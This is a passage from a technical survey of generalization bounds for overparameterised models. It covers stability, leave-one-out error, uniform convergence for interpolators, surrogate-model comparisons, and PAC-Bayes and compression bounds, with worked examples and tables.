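*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to judging measures by their average performance, because a good theory shouldn't fail badly in any situation it covers. The paper compares 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. For each measure, there was some change of settings under which it was always wrong about whether the gap would grow or shrink. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all had trouble with width and depth.

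A valid bound can track the gap without identifying its cause. A support vector machine separates two classes with the smallest weights that achieve a fixed margin, and one bound on its true risk is proportional to the norm of those weights. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound but leaves every prediction the same.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found something similar when they changed the training method. They trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With small training sets and the same learning rate, the path norm was around 100,000 under stochastic gradient descent but around 0.1 under Adam, another common optimiser. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought the path norm back above 100,000. The test error hardly changed. The PAC-Bayes measure was steadier,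 but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn.

### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds use the training algorithm in a different way, by asking how much its output depends on a single example. The expected gap can be written exactly in these terms, as Zhao proves. Let f be the model trained on S, and let fᵢ be the model trained after replacing example zᵢ with a fresh one. Then

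expected gap = average over i of E[loss of fᵢ on zᵢ − loss of f on zᵢ]

This holds because fᵢ was not trained on zᵢ, so the expected loss of fᵢ on zᵢ is the true risk. The loss of f on zᵢ is part of the training risk.

The usual bounds replace this average with a worst case. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if removing one example from any training set changes the expected loss on any example by at most β. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, stability can give guarantees even where uniform convergence fails, because its definition doesn't refer to a class of models. For a loss between 0 and L, the best known bound on the gap is of order β + L/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Lu (2020) prove in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that no general bound of this kind can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

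Uniform stability is poorly suited to models that interpolate noise. Suppose that a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". An interpolating model trained on this example predicts "dog" for it, but a good model trained without it predicts "cat". Removing the example raises the loss on it from 0 to 1, so β is 1 and the bound is vacuous. With q = 0.2, this happens for only about 10% of the examples, so the average change, which equals the gap, is about 0.1.

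*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that if these networks are stable enough, their gap vanishes as n grows. An interpolating network's gap can't vanish when the labels are noisy, so this result can only explain interpolation of clean labels.

Stochastic gradient descent is hard to analyse even with clean labels. Litman and Guo (2026) point out in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that the standard stability argument needs a global limit on how fast the loss can change with the weights, and no such limit is available for neural networks.

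### Leave-one-out error and influence

Another option is to remove one example, retrain, and test the model on that example. The average error over all n examples is the leave-one-out error. Its expected value equals the expected true risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples, whether or not the labels are noisy.

For interpolating kernel machines with square loss, the leave-one-out error can be computed without retraining. If K is the matrix of similarities between training examples, the model trained without example i misses yᵢ by αᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where αᵢ is the example's coefficient in the full model. For the earlier pair of photographs, with similarity 0.99 and labels 1 and −1, the first coefficient is 100 and the first diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is about 50.25, so the error is 1.99. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the machine trained without the first photograph predicts −0.99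 for it and its label is 1.

The leave-one-out error can be far from the true risk if the last example matters a lot. The learner in the modulo 11 example has a true risk of 0 when its guess is right, but without its only training example it would usually be wrong on 10/11 of inputs. Gastpar and colleagues (2025) prove that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss is stable enough when several examples are removed. One can then train without those examples, test on them, and use the result to estimate the full model's true risk. This can work even for an algorithm that interpolates noise, if removing a few examples hardly changes its true risk while changing its predictions on those examples.

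For neural networks, retraining is expensive, so researchers approximate it with influence functions. *Under the Influence* (2026) derives the standard formula. Removing example z changes the weights by approximately

(1/n) · H⁻¹ · g

where g is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The derivation assumes that training has reached a global minimum. In an overparameterised network that fits its data exactly with the square loss, g is zero and H has no inverse, so the formula can't be used without changes.

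Litman and Guo avoid this by tracking how each example affects the outputs throughout training. They express the expected gap as an average of self-influences, where an example's self-influence is the effect of training on it on the model's loss on that same example. In an ideal interpolating classifier, correctly labelled examples would have self-influences near 0 and mislabelled ones near 1. This shows which examples produce the gap, but not, by itself, that the true risk is low.

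One paper divides the possible changes in the training outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it didn't. It proves that errors in the reservoir have no effect on predictions for new examples, and uses this to explain benign overfitting. But errors in the reservoir remain in the training outputs, so this result covers noise that the network has not fitted. If the network interpolates, all the noise it had to fit is in the signal channel.

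Litman and Guo make a separate argument about noise in the signal channel. Gradients from different examples align on real patterns but not on noise, so over many training steps the effect of real patterns on new predictions grows faster than the effect of noise. This is a plausible reason why fitted noise might do little harm, but the proof assumes a form of stability.

### What assumptions about the distribution can add

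Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models should either name the distributions for which it is tight or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off. In the modulo 11 example, assuming that the true function ignores x₂ is enough. The single training example then determines the function, so we know that the learner's true risk is 0.

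Their 2025 work gives a more general example. If some learner is known to predict accurately on every distribution in a collection, then every other algorithm has a tight bound on that collection. Let g be the accurate learner's model and f any other classifier. The true risk of f and the probability that f and g disagree differ by at most the true risk of g, which is small. Measuring disagreement requires new photographs but no labels.

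*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds a trained network's risk by adding its rate of disagreement with a surrogate model to a tight bound on the surrogate's risk. Suppose the surrogate's true risk is at most 0.10 and the two models disagree on 300 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs. With a one-sided margin of 0.012 for sampling error, the network's true risk is at most about 0.142. The network may interpolate noisy labels even if the surrogate doesn't, so the network's gap between training risk and true risk can be large even when the surrogate's is small.

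Assumptions about the inputs can also help without a surrogate. For Gaussian inputs, theorists have proved tight norm-based bounds for some minimum-norm interpolators by applying uniform convergence only to models with zero training risk. Bartlett and Long's theorem does not rule out these bounds, because they don't have to hold when inputs recur.

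## Versions of uniform convergence that explain some interpolating models

The negative theorems leave two ways to use uniform convergence for a model that fits noise. One is to apply it to a related model that doesn't fit the noise, then bound the difference between the two models by other means. The other is to apply it only to models with zero training risk. Theorists have worked out both approaches for linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨w*, x⟩, plus noise with variance σ². The Bayes risk under the square loss is then σ².

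The flipped-set argument also rules out tight two-sided bounds for the minimum-norm interpolator. The example in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* has a few signal coordinates and a very large number of irrelevant "junk" coordinates. A model trained with the sign of every junk coordinate reversed misses each original label by about twice that label's noise. Its average loss on the original training set is about 4σ², while its true risk is close to σ², so a two-sided bound on the gap must be at least about 3σ², however large the training set is.

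### Comparing the model with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model f with a surrogate g, using the identity

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f)]

The identity holds for any g because the added terms cancel. Only the middle bracket, which is the surrogate's own gap, requires uniform convergence.

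For regression, they let g be the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody can train this model in practice because the noise is unknown, but a proof can still refer to it. The table applies the identity to the earlier regression example, with 200 training examples, σ² = 1, five important directions and 20,000 unimportant ones.

| Bracket | What it measures | Average value |
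|---|---|---|
| R(f) − R(g) | Harm that fitting the noise does to new predictions | about 0.035 |
| R(g) − R̂(g) | Gap of the surrogate | about 0.002 |
| R̂(g) − R̂(f) | Training noise that f fits and g doesn't | about 1 |

The weights of g are a projection of the true weights w*, so their norm never exceeds that of w*. The norm of f grows with the training set because f has more noise to fit. Negrea and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap vanishes uniformly, over all the surrogates that any training set could produce, under the usual conditions for benign overfitting. (An earlier version claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, which they corrected.)

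Uniform convergence therefore explains why the model learns the signal, but not why fitting the noise does so little harm. To explain that, Negrea and colleagues use the direct calculation by Bartlett and colleagues, and they interpret the original proof of that result as implicitly using the same surrogate. The last bracket accounts for nearly all of the gap and stays near σ² however much data there is.

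This surrogate does not help when the labels have no noise, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. For such cases, Negrea and colleagues build a surrogate by forgetting part of the training data. They apply it to a version of Nagarajan and Kolter's learner in which each input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learner errs only on mirror images of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped.

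Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with 100 bits each. The surrogate redraws the first 20 bits of every training input at random, relabels the inputs accordingly, and averages the learner's predictions over many redraws. Its error on the mirror images is about one in a million, because 20 random bits rarely match. The first bracket is zero on average, since a redrawn training set is as typical as the original. The resulting bound on the original learner's gap is about 0.014.

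Redrawing every bit would make the method circular. The surrogate would no longer depend on the training set, so its expected training risk would equal the learner's expected true risk, which is what we want to bound. If we redrew no bits, the surrogate would be the original learner.

### Restricting the bound to models that fit the data

In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object that the regression surrogate doesn't show that low norm is the reason for good predictions. The surrogate also gives no guarantee for interpolators whose norm is low but not minimal.

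*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* instead proposes bounding the largest true risk among models that have a norm of at most B and fit the training set exactly. This excludes the model trained on flipped data, whose loss on the actual training set is about 4σ². The idea is standard for noise-free labels. For example, the earlier bound of ln(|H|/δ)/n covers only the models in H that make no training errors.

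Bounding the norm alone isn't enough. In the junk-coordinate example, the largest gap among all models with norms up to that of the minimum-norm interpolator grows without limit as data accumulates. Interpolation alone isn't enough either, because the weights can change by any amount in some directions without affecting the training predictions.

Koehler and colleagues prove a bound of this kind under three assumptions:

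- The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ and have at least as many coordinates as there are training examples.
- The labels are ⟨w*, x⟩ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- B is at least the norm of w*.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating w with norm at most B then satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · Tr(Σ)/n

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the input variances, which equals the expected squared length of an input. The correction γ approaches zero as n grows. Apart from γ, the right-hand side is essentially the square of the Rademacher complexity of linear functions with norm at most B.

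The proof looks for the worst interpolator, which is a maximisation problem involving a random matrix with n rows. A theorem by Gordon about Gaussian processes lets Koehler and colleagues replace the matrix with two random vectors. In the simpler problem, every interpolator approximately satisfies

n · R(w) ≤ ⟨h, w − w*⟩²

where h is a single random input. The right-hand side is at most about B² times the squared length of h, and dividing by n gives the bound.

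### How the norm reflects the noise

The bound doesn't contain σ², but the norm needed to interpolate depends on it. Suppose the inputs have a few high-variance directions, which determine the signal, and a long tail of low-variance ones with total variance T. The tail part of each training input then has a squared length of about T, and these parts are nearly perpendicular to each other.

As in the earlier regression example, the model can fit noise ξᵢ in the i-th label by adding ξᵢ/T times the tail part of xᵢ to its weights. The squared length of this change is (ξᵢ/T)² · T = ξᵢ²/T. Since the n changes are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to

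(ξ₁² + … + ξₙ²)/T ≈ nσ²/T

Fitting the noise therefore requires a norm of about σ√(n/T). If the tail contains most of the total variance, T is close to Tr(Σ), and substituting this norm for B gives

B² · Tr(Σ)/n ≈ (σ²n/T) · T/n = σ²

which is the Bayes risk. Koehler and colleagues make this rigorous by proving that the minimum norm is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). The true risk of the minimum-norm interpolator then approaches σ² under essentially the same conditions on effective ranks as in the original theorem on benign overfitting.

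They also ran a simulation with n = 200 and σ² = 1/2. One input direction had variance 1 and determined the signal, and the others shared a variance of at most 1. For each number of dimensions, they averaged 400 trials and compared the interpolator's true risk with ‖w‖² · Tr(Σ)/n, the bound without its correction.

The table makes the same comparison with values calculated from the formulas in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. Both n = 200 and the signal stay the same, a total variance of 10 is spread over a huge number of junk directions, and the noise varies.

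| Bayes risk σ² | Squared norm | Bound without γ | True risk | Risk of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 80.1 | 4.4 | 4.02 | 4.5 |

Belkin doubted that a capacity term could reflect the noise level. Here it does, because fitting noisier labels requires a larger norm. In every row, the bound lies between the Bayes risk and the risk of always predicting zero, as the noise argument requires.

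The bound can also be accurate for a useless model. Suppose there are 2,000 directions, each with variance 1. With n = 200 and σ² = 0.5, the limits in *Optimistic Rates* by Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021) give a true risk of about 1.01 and a bound of about 1.06, but always predicting zero has a risk of 1.

Because the bound is uniform, it also covers training methods that don't quite find the smallest norm. In the junk-coordinate example, an interpolating model with α times the minimum norm has a true risk of at most α²σ² in the limit, and some models reach this value. A norm 10% above the minimum can therefore raise the risk by up to 21%.

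### Why the constants have to be exact

Multiplying the bound in the last row of the table by only 1.1 would make it larger than the risk of predicting zero. Bounds for interpolators existed before 2020, but their constants were far too large. *Optimistic Rates* reports that a general result from 2010 contained a hidden factor of 200,000 · (ln n)³, which is about 30 million for n = 200.

Such a factor matters less in classical problems, where the squared Rademacher complexity shrinks as 1/n and enough data offsets the factor. When a model interpolates noise, the squared complexity stays near σ², so any constant above 1 keeps the bound above the Bayes risk however large n is.

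Koehler and colleagues reduce the leading constant to 1, but their correction γ is large for small samples. In the version with explicit constants, γ includes a term of up to 66·√(ln(1/δ)/n), and the theorem applies only if γ is at most 1. With δ = 0.05, this requires at least about 13,000 examples, and reducing the term to 0.1 requires about 1.3 million. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the simulation, which has 200 examples, although the formula without γ works well there. *Optimistic Rates* lowers the constant from 66 to 32, which cuts the required number of examples to about a quarter.

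### Models that fit only part of the noise

Practitioners often stop before exact interpolation. Zhou and colleagues extend the bound to any training risk. With the same Gaussian assumptions, and ignoring small corrections, all linear models with norm at most B satisfy

R(w) ≤ (√R̂(w) + Rad)²

where Rad is their Rademacher complexity, about B·√(Tr(Σ)/n). With zero training risk, this reduces to the bound for interpolators.

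Suppose that a model has learned the signal and fits half of the noise in each label. Its mean squared training error R̂ is then σ²/4, so √R̂ is σ/2. Fitting half of the noise takes half the norm needed to fit all of it, so Rad is also about σ/2. The sum is about σ, and the bound is again about σ². The same happens for any other fraction, because fitting more noise lowers the first term and raises the second by about the same amount.

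Zhou and colleagues prove that if overfitting is benign, weakening the weight penalty hardly changes the true risk once the penalty is weak enough for the model to fit the signal. In their test with 600 examples and 12,000 dimensions, the bound stayed close to the true risk for all penalty strengths, although the training risk and the norm varied a lot.

The same theory covers ordinary regression with fewer coordinates than examples, where interpolation is impossible. With half as many coordinates as examples, the training risk is about σ²/2 and the true risk is about 2σ². A version of the bound gives this value for the true risk, even though the model isn't close to optimal.

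### Why Bartlett and Long's theorem still holds

Bartlett and Long proved that a bound on excess risk that depends only on the learned model, n and δ must sometimes be loose. Koehler and colleagues give two reasons why their own result doesn't contradict this.

First, their bound relies on the training risk being zero. In Bartlett and Long's problem with recurring inputs, the training risk is above zero. A bound for interpolators doesn't have to hold there, so it can be small for the problem with new inputs, even though both problems produce the same models.

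The formula from *Optimistic Rates* gives sensible values for both problems if Rad counts only the low-variance directions. With new inputs, the training risk is 0 and the squared complexity is about 0.83σ², which matches the true risk. With recurring inputs, the training risk is about 0.28σ² and the squared complexity about 0.60σ². The formula gives (√0.28 + √0.60)²·σ², or about 1.7σ², while the true risk is about 1.42σ². No theorem guarantees the 1.7σ² figure, since recurring inputs aren't Gaussian, but the example shows how much information the training risk adds to the norm.

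The second reason is that Koehler and colleagues bound the gap, while Bartlett and Long's theorem concerns the excess risk. One can calculate the 0.57 in the middle row of the table from the learned weights and the average squared length of the inputs. This value is an upper bound on the true risk, but it is consistent with a Bayes risk of either 0.5 or 0. To prove that the excess risk is small, one also needs the norm calculation, which uses σ² and the input variances.

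### Other losses, other data and networks

*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, by Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), drops the assumption that the labels are linear in the inputs. The labels can be any function of a few weighted sums of the inputs, plus noise that needn't be Gaussian. The theory also covers classifiers that separate two classes with the largest possible margin, and bounds their squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x))². A low squared hinge loss implies a nearly optimal error rate only in some settings.

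Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, explain why the bound involves square roots. Classical theory bounds the difference between true and training risk for losses that change at a limited rate as the prediction changes. The square loss has no such limit, but its square root, |f(x) − y|, does. The same kind of bound therefore holds for the difference between the square roots of the two risks. They use this bound to prove benign overfitting in several new problems, such as recovering weights when the sign of every output is unknown.

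Their results include a two-layer network in which both layers are trained, but all its hidden units use the same weighted sum of the inputs and differ only in their thresholds and output weights. The correction term also grows with the number of hidden units, so the network can't have more units than there are training examples. The 2022 theory doesn't cover ordinary two-layer networks or problems with more than two classes, because Gordon's theorem doesn't apply to their vector-valued outputs.

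All these results assume Gaussian inputs. The 2022 simulations suggest that the bound often works for other inputs, but Zhou, Dai and colleagues give an example where it is false. In their example, one coordinate x₁ is Gaussian, and the junk coordinates are Gaussian noise multiplied by h = 1 + |x₁|, so they are uncorrelated with x₁ but their typical size depends on it. The label is h².

In this example, labels that are hard to predict belong to inputs with large junk parts, so fitting them takes a smaller norm than in the Gaussian calculation. For large n, the Gaussian formula gives an upper bound of about 12.9 on the interpolator's true risk. This bound fails here because no weighted sum of the inputs has a risk below about 19.6. A corrected bound exists, but it divides each example's loss by h², so it doesn't directly bound the ordinary square loss.

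Random features resemble the hidden units of an untrained network. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) notes that earlier work proved them equivalent to Gaussian inputs when the numbers of examples, features and input coordinates grow in proportion. It finds that this equivalence can fail under quadratic scaling, and proves that the training error matches that of a modified reference model.

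Even with Gaussian inputs, the conditions can be extreme. Koehler and colleagues also study interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute weights. In the junk-coordinate example, they prove that the risk of these interpolators approaches the Bayes risk if the number of coordinates grows faster than exponentially with the number of examples n, and eⁿ is about 10⁸⁷ when n is 200.

### Whether the bound is still "what you see is what you get"

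*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* quotes a 2019 talk in which Belkin said that no uniform bounds were tight enough to explain interpolation and that there was "no reason they should exist". Such a bound now exists for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. It has the form he criticised, training risk plus a capacity term, with the training risk equal to zero.

It doesn't support the idea behind the phrase, however. In the table, the training risk is always 0 while the true risk ranges from 0.05 to 4.02, so all the information about the true risk comes from the norm. The extended bound keeps a role for the training risk, but what it limits is the difference between square roots. Written as a bound on the ordinary gap, it becomes

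R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ 2·√R̂(w)·Rad + Rad²

so the capacity term itself depends on the training risk.

Whether this still counts as uniform convergence is mostly a question of terminology. One could object that the set of models depends on the training data, unlike the sets in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. But textbooks have long used the term for bounds that cover only models without training errors, and which models those are also depends on the training data.

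The bound is useful for choosing among interpolators that have the same training risk, because it is lowest for the one with the smallest norm, but we need to know which norm to use. *Optimistic Rates* describes the right complexity measure for neural networks as an open question, and in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the spectral-norm bound ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order.

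## Bounds based on compression and prior preference

An older family of bounds replaces the norm with a preference, stated in advance, for some models over others. The bound is small if training picks a favoured model that fits the data. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such bounds already account for the behaviour of overparameterised networks.

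### The countable-hypothesis bound

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the models, while the countable-hypothesis bound divides it unequally, according to a prior weight P(h) for each model h. We fix these weights before seeing the training set, and they must add up to at most 1. The list of models can be infinite.

For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true risk exceeds the training risk by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Now choose a separate margin t(h) for each model so that

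exp(−2n·t(h)²) = δ·P(h)

By the union bound, some model exceeds its margin with probability at most the sum of all the δ·P(h), which is at most δ. Solving for t(h) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Suppose half of the prior weight is spread evenly over 1,000 classifiers and the other half over 2^10,000 others. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.01 for the first group and 0.26 for the second. If all the classifiers had equal weight, the margin would be 0.26 for all of them. Wilson stresses that the prior doesn't have to be correct or used in training. The bound still holds if the prior is a poor choice, but it is loose.

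One way to choose a prior is to choose a file format. If no file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^−k, where k is each file's length in bits, add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior weights. A model that takes k bits to store then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The ideal value of k is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit. If the model makes no training errors, the earlier argument for perfect fits gives the alternative bound (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

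With 50,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 allows a network description of about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. A ResNet-18 with 11.7 million 32-bit weights, stored without compression, would have a margin of about 51. So these bounds are useful only for networks that can be compressed enormously.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single model with a probability distribution Q over models, which may depend on the training data. To make a prediction, one draws a model from Q at random. In the version that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, quote, with probability at least 1 − δ,

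average true risk ≤ average training risk + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws.

The KL(Q‖P) term is smaller when Q spreads its probability over many models that work about equally well instead of picking one. Suppose the prior covers 2^20 networks equally and 2^12 of them work about equally well. Naming one network takes 20 bits, so its complexity term is 20·ln 2, or 13.9. If Q picks uniformly at random from the 2^12, KL(Q‖P) is only 8·ln 2, or 5.5. A network whose predictions hardly change when its weights are perturbed can therefore have a smaller term than one that needs exact weights.

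Another choice of Q is the prior restricted to models that fit the training set perfectly. KL(Q‖P) is then ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the total prior weight of those models. Statisticians call P(S) the marginal likelihood. If the prior describes a network with random weights, P(S) is the probability that such a network fits all the training labels.

### Bounds for image networks

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy trained a network in the ordinary way, then optimised a PAC-Bayes bound to find a large region of good weights around the trained weights. On a two-class version of MNIST, the bound on the error was 16.1%, while the test error was about 2.5%.

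*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the compression approach to much larger problems. It calls its bounds "far from tight", but says better compression would improve them a lot. Its example is an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, compressed to 30 KiB. The square-root formula above would bound that network's error at about 36%, not far above its 30% test error.

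Lotfi and colleagues improved the compression. They train a list w of d numbers, where d is much smaller than the number of weights D, and set the weights to θ₀ + Aw. The starting weights θ₀ and the random matrix A are fixed in advance. They then round the numbers in w to a few learned values and store the common values in fewer bits. For MNIST, the best compressed network takes 0.38 KB. The square-root formula gives a margin of about 0.13 for that size, and a sharper PAC-Bayes formula gives a total bound of 11.6%.

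| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound, 2018 | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column are much tighter, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they explain little. They train a network on one part of the training set, centre the prior on it, and apply the bound to the remaining examples. The network changes so little after the first stage that KL(Q‖P) is almost zero. The bound then amounts to Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data, and does not explain why the first stage worked. Wilson cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as an example of how tight these bounds can be,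 without mentioning that its prior was trained on part of the data.

The tightest recent bounds also rely on held-out examples. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrain a network on four fifths of the data and classify the remaining fifth by nearest neighbours in the retrained network's last hidden layer. They add up the error rate of this nearest-neighbour rule, how often the rule disagrees with the retrained network, and how often the retrained network disagrees with the original one. For a ResNet-50, the resulting bound is 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error is 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on MNIST, it is 2.6%. These bounds cover the original network without compressing or randomising it.

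They also report a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet for a nearest-neighbour rule that uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on other images. None of these bounds contains a complexity term. For image networks trained from scratch, the bounds that Lotfi and colleagues computed with a prior fixed in advance therefore better indicate what compression alone can guarantee.

### Wilson's argument that generalisation never needed rethinking

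Wilson argues from the countable-hypothesis bound that people can prevent overfitting without ruling models out. They can use a class flexible enough to fit anything, as long as the learner prefers simple models among those that fit. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias.

His first demonstration is a polynomial of degree 150. Training minimises the error plus a penalty of 2^j·w_j² on the coefficient of x^j, which penalises high powers far more than low ones. The polynomial follows simple and more complicated curves reasonably well, and can also fit pure noise perfectly. In another test, he gave a degree-15 polynomial a milder penalty of this kind and compared it with unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15. With 10 to 100 training points, the penalised polynomial matched or outperformed both on all three target functions.

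The second demonstration uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions closely related to kernel machines. It fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even with some labels altered, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are altered, as it did for the networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. The marginal likelihood also falls, so the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound gets worse as prediction gets harder. The bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues proposed a good measure should.

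The compression bounds pass the same test. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, a compressed network that fitted them took more space than the labels themselves, and the error bound rose to 100%. Shuffling the pixels instead made convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, harder to compress than plain networks of the same size. The convolutional networks lost their advantage in both the bounds and accuracy.

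Wilson also argues that larger networks have a stronger preference for simple functions, because a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data produce simple functions. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and the network still predicted competitively. He also claims that recent bounds get tighter as networks grow, but this is doubtful for image networks. He cites Lotfi and colleagues for this claim, although they list as a limitation that their bounds favour smaller networks when larger ones tend to predict better.

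The demonstrations show that flexible models needn't overfit and that this isn't unique to neural networks, but they are less informative about benign overfitting in the strict sense. Wilson uses the term for a model that can fit noise but predicts well when the data have structure. The polynomial shows this with separate datasets. Only the Gaussian process fits a mixture of signal and noise, and Wilson claims "respectable generalization" for it without comparing its risk with the Bayes risk.

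### What it costs to store noise

The following calculation, which comes from neither Wilson nor his critics, tests these bounds on interpolated noise. Take two classes with labels that are certain apart from the coin flips, so that a fraction q/2 of the labels are wrong at random. Anyone who has the photographs and an interpolating model can read off every training label. The model must therefore contain enough information to identify the wrong ones, which on average takes at least n·h(q/2) bits, where

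h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy. No prior fixed in advance can avoid this cost, and neither can a PAC-Bayes bound if every model in Q interpolates.

The table gives the lowest values the bounds can then take for large n. The last column uses the bound for perfect fits with (1 − ε)ⁿ itself instead of the approximation exp(−εn).

| q | Bayes risk | Bits per label | Square-root bound | Perfect-fit bound | Perfect-fit bound, exact form |
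|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

At q = 0.8, the square-root bound is worse than guessing. The exact form stays just inside Belkin's range of 0.4 to 0.5, but only if describing the real pattern in the photographs takes no bits. At q = 0.2, the bounds can guarantee better predictions than guessing, but they are about three to four times the Bayes risk. More data doesn't help, because the number of bits grows in proportion to n.

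The bounds get even worse for models that overfit benignly. Suppose that q = 0.2 and that an interpolating model disagrees with the best classifier on a fraction ε of photographs. For any one such model, fixed in advance, to fit the training set, all the photographs with wrong labels must fall in the region of disagreement and all the others outside it. The probability of this is about

ε^(0.1n) · (1 − ε)^(0.9n)

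The models that fit therefore rarely have much more total prior weight than this. The smaller ε is, the less weight they have, and the more bits it takes to describe one of them.

| Share of photographs where the model disagrees with the best classifier | True risk | Lowest possible bound (exact form) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.50 |

The lowest possible bound rises as the predictions improve, because confining the noise to a small region takes more information than letting it spread. A learner that always chose the shortest description that fits the data would tend towards the first row, which has the same true risk as the nearest-neighbour rule. Averaging the predictions of many such models, as a Gaussian process does, could cancel much of the noise, but the bound would not show the improvement.

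These bounds can still rank datasets and architectures. Zhang and Louis computed the marginal-likelihood bound for 10,000 FashionMNIST images in two classes, and it rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. It also ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. But a bound that rises with label noise doesn't explain why a particular model can fit the noise and lose almost no accuracy on new data.

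A model that doesn't interpolate needs no bits to encode the noise. If a 3,000-bit classifier ignores the noise and has a training risk of 0.1, the square-root bound on its true risk is about 0.24 for 50,000 examples and 0.11 for 5 million. An interpolating model that disagrees with this classifier on only 0.1% of photographs has nearly the same true risk. With the disagreement measured on 10,000 unlabelled photographs, Bazinet and colleagues' method would give the interpolating model a bound of about 0.26 for 50,000 examples. The prior explains why the simple classifier predicts well, but the measured disagreement shows only that fitting the noise did little harm, not why.

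### Bounds that cover a different model

People usually deploy a network with its full set of weights, while the published bounds often cover a compressed or randomised version of it. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a bound on the compressed network can be extended to the original.

Wilson replies that the countable-hypothesis bound applies to ordinary networks with fixed weights, since a computer stores every weight in finitely many bits. He is right, but the bound's margin for the uncompressed ResNet-18 above is 51. He also says that networks trained in a small subspace often predict nearly as well as the originals, so the bounds describe models that people might use. This argument is more convincing for MNIST than for ImageNet. The compressed ImageNet network takes 46.3 KB, which gives a margin of about 0.32, or 32 percentage points, in the square-root formula, so most of its bound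 of about 94% comes from its training errors.

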